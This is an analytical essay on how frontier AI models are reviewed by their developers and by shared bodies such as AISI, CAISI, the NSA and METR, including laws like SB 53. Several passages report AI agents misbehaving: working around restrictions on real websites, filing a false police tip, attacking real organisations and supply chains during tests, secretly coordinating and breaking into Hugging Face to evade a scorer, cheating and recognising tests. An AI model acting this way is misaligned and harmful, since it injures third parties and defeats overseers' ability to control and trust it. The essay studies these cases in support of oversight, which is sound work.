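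These differences can change a reviewer's conclusion. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a working weapon from 0.1% to 0.3%. A reviewer looking for significant help might be alarmed that the chance has tripled. A reviewer looking for expected harm also has to estimate how many people will try. If ten novices try each year and a success would kill 100,000 people, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. If one novice tries every ten years, it adds 20. No test of the model could show how many people will try.

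The companies first took precautions against this danger within about three months of each other.

| Date | Company and model | Judgment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection | Stronger filters and security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated the model as "High" without definite proof | The safeguards for that level |
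| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached the early-warning level, but not shown to have reached the critical one | Extra precautions and more testing |

The judgments come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* and Google's model card for Deep Think. In November 2025, Google concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that this newer model had still not reached the critical level.

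Anthropic has since kept its stronger protection in place. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, as McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The blocked accounts show that people try to use the models for dangerous work, but not how many attempts the company missed.

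### Whether the models or the reviewers differed

Three companies with separate staff all became worried in the same summer, probably because their models were improving quickly at biology. If the reviewers' temperaments had mattered most, the dates would probably have been further apart, although each company could also see what its rivals had announced.

Differences between the reviewers and their rules probably explain much of why the companies labelled their results differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied their stronger safeguards because they were unsure, while Google DeepMind had an intermediate level for a model that was worrying but not proven dangerous. If the companies had swapped models, as two boards might swap hospitals, Google DeepMind's reviewers might well have recorded an early warning for Claude Opus 4 and taken many of the precautions Anthropic took. Nobody has published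 such a swap, so outsiders can't measure how much of the difference came from the models.

Better evidence concerns another danger, that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. METR read a private version of the relevant part of Anthropic's August report, along with other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both sides were judging the same models, so the disagreement must have come from how they read the evidence or the threshold.

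On November 9, 2026, Anthropic stated in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold for accelerating AI research, but called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the whole company. The policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as observed progress. An outsider who read only the model report could easily have thought the threshold was still some way off.

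When Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that capability thresholds were less clear than it had hoped. By then its staff were finding it hard to show, without subjective judgments, that a model hadn't reached the threshold for AI research. A written threshold therefore doesn't guarantee consistent decisions, just as "minimal risk" didn't guarantee them from the IRBs.

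### What insiders can see and do

Company staff have the local knowledge of a hospital's own review board, along with some advantages that no hospital board has. They can test a half-finished model every week, look at the data it was trained on, and talk to the engineer who changed the training method last month. They can also examine the weights directly and remove the filters to find out what a thief could do with the model.

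Developers use their newest models internally, often to write code and do research, and a dangerous model could cause harm there before it is released, or even if it never is. Anthropic's policy covers internal use, but if an internal model turns out to be much riskier than earlier ones, the company has up to 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may be using the model before outsiders know anything about it.

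Knowing the system also helps staff attack it. Anthropic used to pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It then built an automated system to search for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this work in October, nearly three months early, after comparing the system's results on its biological weapons filters with those of the hundreds of people in its reward programme. An outside tester could hardly have built such a system without a lot of help from the company. However, Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

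Secrecy is a further reason to keep some review inside. A detailed account of how a model helped with a virus could help a terrorist, and a company won't want competitors to read its training methods. But secrecy is a weaker reason to have no outside reviewers than to choose them carefully. METR read confidential material and published its conclusions, while Anthropic kept the right to remove secrets. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the missing material mattered.

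Insiders can also stop work before there is a finished model to test. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company delayed the run mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

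Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, while delaying pretraining also postpones any harm the model might do inside the company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small mainly because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

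Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but it seems right that slowing the use of a new model in research delays automation more than starting one training run late.

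But the delay was also meant to improve security. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, they will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Nobody outside the company has yet shown how much the security improved. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company thinking only of its next quarter would certainly have avoided the delay, so it is fair evidence that internal review can restrain a developer, though it also depended on Anthropic's leaders wanting to be restrained.

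### Writing the rules and marking the work

A company can change its own rules when it finds them inconvenient. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. This may be true, but competitors could use the same argument, in which case no developer would stop.

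OpenAI also loosened a promise. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 framework, it can release a model with "High" capability if it judges the safeguards adequate. This change is reasonable in principle, because a dangerous ability matters less if nobody can access it. But the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

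Google DeepMind has received similar criticism. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, is positive about the tracked capability levels and stronger security standard that the company added in April 2026, but calls the new governance section thin. It argues that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

Smaller changes can also matter. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stronger protection, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal the weights, and that a terrorist was more likely to get help through a jailbreak. Anthropic didn't need outside approval for the change, though an outside board might have accepted its argument.

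In 2024, looking back on the first year of its policy, the company also disclosed some of its own failures (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, then extended the deadline to six months because rushing made the tests worse. The three-day delay was trivial, and the company deserves credit for admitting it, but the same organisation broke the rule, assessed the breach and relaxed the rule.

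Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's own judgment also affects whether it must admit outside reviewers. A full external review is required if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out something important, but Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company also let METR examine the August report before it had concluded that the threshold was met.

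When a developer delays a release, it bears the cost, but most of the benefit may go to other people. Suppose a delay would cost the developer $1 billion in sales and reduce the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, the delay prevents $5 billion of expected damage, five times its cost. But if the company could lose at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, the delay reduces the company's own expected loss by only $500 million, half the cost of the delay. Its managers would then have a financial reason to go ahead even if they assessed the danger perfectly.

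Competition makes waiting harder. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. The signatories include many of the people best placed to see how internal review works under pressure.

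Even when a company reports carefully, the public depends on its choices about what to disclose. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't.

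### The OpenAI dismissals

Internal reviewers can protect the public only if they can report bad news without losing their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

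The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which had investigated misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents that summer. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

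Outsiders can't settle which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect its secrets, and somebody who works on safety can break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make other employees who find a problem more cautious about how much they tell outside evaluators, for fear of being dismissed too. OpenAI also conducted its own investigation of the dispute, although it had an interest in the result.

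Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this danger. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company also promises not to retaliate or use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These protections might not help an employee accused of giving confidential information to an outsider, the accusation OpenAI made.

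### Anthropic's unintended actions

On the day that OpenAI announced the dismissals, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, while staff were testing or using the models. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

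In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little damage, but a false accusation that reached a detective could have harmed an innocent person.

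The case supports arguments both for and against internal review. Anthropic's staff had the records needed to trace what the model had done, and they could shut off internet access across the company at once. An outside body that tested only finished models might never have learned of the tip. But the company's privileged access didn't help the police for two months, because nobody had noticed the problem and told them. The tests also caused some of the incidents, so the people responsible for finding dangerous behaviour had to investigate their own department's work.

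Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour. The plan might shorten such delays, depending on whether the company counts routine tests as critical development and how quickly a person reads the warnings.

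## AI testing by governments and other shared bodies

A developer knows its own model best, but it sees little of its competitors' unreleased models. A testing institute can run the same tests on models from several companies and compare how dangerous they are. But it depends on the companies for early access, because neither British nor US national law requires them to submit a model before release.

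### Who does the testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that commit each company to work with AISI. The institute also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its new director,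 Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who left the post after four days, reportedly under pressure.

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Staff with both duties may hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign government could use to justify new rules.

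The non-profit METR takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments but accepts free use of their models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, took on a testing role in 2026.

| Body | Type | Main subjects | What the public sees |
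|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government | Hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, misbehaviour by models | Frequent results, including on American models |
| US centre | Commerce Department | Unclassified tests of hacking, biology and chemistry | Recently, mostly assessments of Chinese models |
| NSA | Defense Department | Classified tests of hacking | No results so far |
| METR | Non-profit | Misbehaviour by models, companies' own risk reports | Reports from which the company can remove secrets |

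### How a shared test works

The developer and the institute first agree on what the institute may see and what it must keep secret. NIST's early agreements gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. A company might want such an agreement, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, because governments know about threats to national security, while Microsoft knows how AI systems behave in large-scale customer use.

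The institute also needs the right version of the model for what it wants to measure. A test with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get the model to do, while a test with them off shows what it could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way round its filters. When the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they compared it with American models tested with their safeguards off, because they wanted to measure the most each model could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

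Testers often have little time. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the release. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was set up online.

One of these tests used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest at hacking among models with published weights, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

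The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

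AISI also attacks developers' safeguards and tests the monitoring systems that companies use internally. In April 2026 it published an update on testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. An AI tester can put a model in an invented office and watch what it does, whereas a hospital's reviewers can't test a drug's harms on invented patients.

Such tests can affect people and systems outside them. In the summer of 2026 AISI discovered that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. MLex reports that AISI changed its test procedures as a result. In October AISI published a study of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and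 Meta have each disclosed that a model broke into another organisation's systems during safety testing. Moving tests from companies to governments therefore doesn't make them safe, and whoever runs them needs good containment, as a virus laboratory does.

The incident also helps to show that a shared body can notice problems common to several developers' models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had then seen the same kind of misbehaviour in models from two competing companies, much as a single IRB may notice the same side effect in patients at several hospitals. A developer looking only at its own model might have blamed a quirk of that model's training.

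Once the institute has its results, it can warn the developer and publish a report, but it can't block a release. The developer may fix the problem, release the model anyway, or stop sending models to that institute.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made classified testing a formal part of the American system. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computers, decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers.

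Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. This is meant to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model.

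The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1. Government testers could have it from the beginning of September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so the testers might get the model only a few days before the banks do.

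The order covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers. The US centre can test for biological dangers under its own agreements, but the NSA has the main role in the classified programme.

The NSA's director decides what counts as a covered model, after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director therefore both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agencies to catch a mistake. IRBs, by contrast, apply a Common Rule that other people wrote. The order is less clear than the federation's criticism suggests. It tells three departments to develop the tests and set the threshold together, then gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase could refer to the threshold, the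 decision about a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, one agency makes the final decision, and a company that disagrees has no stated right of appeal.

The NSA was an obvious choice because few organisations know more about breaking into computers. But it also has an interest in the result, because it may want to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. That interest wouldn't necessarily lead the NSA to hide a danger, and it might even make the testing more thorough, but outsiders can't check.

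The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, the secret definition could be too narrow, or the testing period could be too short. The order also provides no new money. If federal computers hold sensitive details of several companies' models, spies could steal them all by breaking into one place.

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release, but the government has used pressure outside the framework. PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) reported that the administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns about two weeks after the order. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, a decision the companies had previously made themselves.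 The CNBC article, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Even so, companies that have seen a competitor forced to disable a model may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

### The unpublished framework

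In early August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not release the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that officials would review the finished version with companies the next day. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the companies at that review included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

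The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, which should explain how the government will protect a company's secrets, what it may do with a model and how it will help choose trusted partners. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project. The non-profit had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September.

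The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and a criminal could learn which attacks the government fears most. These reasons don't apply to rules about how many days the testers get or how a bank can become a trusted partner. IRBs keep protocols confidential while applying published rules, and the government could do the same.

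Secrecy also favours the three largest companies, which had a chance to shape the rules. A small company can't tell whether its next model might be covered. Nolan describes complaints from smaller developers and critics' fear that the US government may be deciding privately which companies get a head start.

### Reported limits on the two institutes

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of June, Senator Budd's office released his *CAISI Letter* (2026), which asks two White House officials to let the centre publish its research where possible. It describes an instruction to "cease" publication,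 which sounds more permanent than a pause, but it cites the Journal's article and so does not confirm the story independently.

The centre kept publishing assessments after the reported instruction. NIST lists assessments from that period of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but none devoted to an American model. This fits an instruction that applied only to American models, but the evidence is weak because the centre had published very few assessments of American models before June either.

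AISI publishes much more about them. In April 2026, for instance, it reported on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and of GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. Limiting AISI's access would therefore deprive the public of one of its main independent sources of information.

Such a limit seems to have existed for a few weeks. Politico reported on September 24 that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain, according to RIA Novosti (2026), whose headline called this a ban. Reuters, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), described it as a request and reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. US agencies would therefore test first.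 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the story the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but got no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic. Both the request and its reversal therefore rest on press reports.

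The security argument for the request had some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, it is safer for few people to have it until the flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and AISI can help to find the flaws. The episode also shows that a shared body can easily lose access. AISI had agreements with both companies, but a request from the companies' own government was apparently enough to interrupt those agreements.

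### Whether evaluators agree

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of separate assessments of the same models by several AI institutes, like the comparisons of ethics committees that separately reviewed the same protocols.

The British and American institutes published joint assessments of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. The Kimi K3 report gives a single set of scores, so readers can't tell whether the two teams would have reached the same conclusion on their own.

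Institutes from several countries also run exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. AISI describes the exercise's purpose as improving the methods for such tests, which is different from measuring how often the institutes agree. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, its members were still working out best practice and listing open questions.

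OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to an independent check in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Both findings could be right because the companies tested different things. A competitor has a good reason to look hard for faults, but it also gains if the other company looks bad.

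METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the company's early-warning threshold is better evidence, because both applied the same rule to the same models. But one case can't show how common disagreement is.

*TASTE* (August 2026) also provides some evidence on how far experts agree about AI safety in general. Baig, Joren and Benton used 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that human experts would agree with the study's expert labels 77% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.54, or moderate. That is higher than the agreement among the English ethics committees in the Midlands. But choosing the more promising research proposal differs from deciding whether a model is dangerous, so the figure is only a rough guide.

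AI tests produce numbers, which can make them look more consistent than committees. Chance still matters when a test has few attempts. Suppose a model can complete a simulated attack 10% of the time, and two institutes each let it try ten times. Each institute has a 35% chance of seeing no success at all, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The chance that one reports that the model can complete the attack and the other reports that it can't is:

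2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.45

The institutes would contradict each other almost half the time even though they ran the same test on the same model. With 50 attempts each, they would do so only about 1% of the time. Testers can remove most of this noise by repeating the test, which is expensive but possible, whereas an IRB can't meet 50 times to consider one protocol.

Other differences come from testers' choices, and repeating the tests won't remove them. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared and how fast AI seemed to be improving. In the Kimi K3 test, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An institute with a lower limit might have recorded no success, and one with a higher limit might have recorded several. Testers must also decide what to do about cheating, which AISI found in all its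 hacking tests. If a model gets the right answer by breaking the rules, one institute may count that as a failure and another as a worrying success.

Models are also increasingly likely to identify their situation as a possible test, which makes any evaluator's results less reliable. One agent inside AISI's own test system inferred the institute's name.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

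Shared bodies can also investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine how the agents behaved.

In the test, ExploitGym, agents had to attack a piece of software using one particular flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that couldn't solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they were trying to get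 past it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not do this.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. In June, agents had gained administrator access to the company's internal software store and left messages for one another there. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated, closed the weakness and deleted the stored messages. It approved a restart on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to communicate through the same system. People with full access to a system can therefore fix the fault they find but miss the behaviour behind it.

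The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. At first they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, for a total of about 1,300. METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. An outside body working only from OpenAI's public statements could not have examined the transcripts or questioned the researchers.

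But OpenAI controlled what they could investigate. It set the dates, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded how effective the safeguards were, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR could not run the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and withheld from its own researchers. METR had to take the company's word for some facts, such as the deletion of the earlier messages.

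OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. As in its review of Anthropic's report, METR could state whether the company had removed anything important without disclosing it. METR reported that, apart from the cuts it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because readers learn where information was removed, even if they can't see it.

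METR did not take a fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with developers, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some decisions about drafting and removing material, but stood by their conclusions. A commercial IRB that fears losing a customer faces much the same pressure.

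The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had contained only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours in total, which is more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR found no sign that the agents had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

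According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and try to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, then judge whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower inquiry first to give the public the basic facts quickly.

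A reader commenting on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access". The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates American air crashes and doesn't need an airline's invitation. Trump's new AI task force took a smaller step on October 9, when, according to The Straits Times, it announced that developers must report security incidents. A company can meet that requirement without giving investigators access.

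## Dividing AI review between developers and shared bodies

A single board saves work when twenty hospitals would otherwise each review the same kidney trial. But AI developers rarely repeat one another's reviews, because each tests its own model. Moving all the testing to one institute would therefore remove little duplication and probably wouldn't make releases faster.

AI companies review their own models, much as animal and biosafety committees each judge their own institution's work. When Plous and Herzog had a second animal committee review each protocol, its decisions were unrelated to the first committee's. Nobody has run that test on AI companies, but they define the danger of biological weapons differently, so their standards probably differ too. A shared body could apply one standard to every model.

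Unequal standards also do more damage in AI than in animal research. An animal committee that is too lenient doesn't harm animals at other universities, but if one AI developer is too lenient, people all over the world may be able to misuse its model, however careful the other developers were.

Some of the medical findings apply directly to AI review. Local staff know things that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about, and reviewers who need customers have a reason to be lenient. Hospitals in the European head-injury study waited longest in countries that added a central review and kept most of the local ones, and AI rules that did the same would probably be slow too. But the medical evidence can't show that a shared body would make AI safer, because nobody has measured whether single boards make patients safer.

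### Laws and proposals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave the review to developers but make them disclose more of it. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish reports on its models. It must also send state officials its risk assessments and tell them about critical safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

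California's SB 53 is based on the principle of "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). As Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own precautions because they have most of the technical knowledge, and the government checks their claims. So far, the state has relied more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. Singer and colleagues think it still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

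In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't require any outside verification, so the state may end up enforcing it only against fairly blatant violations. The group quotes the California report's warning that transparency is not enough, because tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence was available.

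The definition of an incident is also narrow. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls can also count, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody was hurt.

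Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, but added an outside audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant.

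Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model's hacking ability. An auditor could discover that staff had skipped a model. But if the framework sets the danger threshold too high, the company can follow it and pass the audit. A yearly audit may also come months after the company releases a dangerous model.

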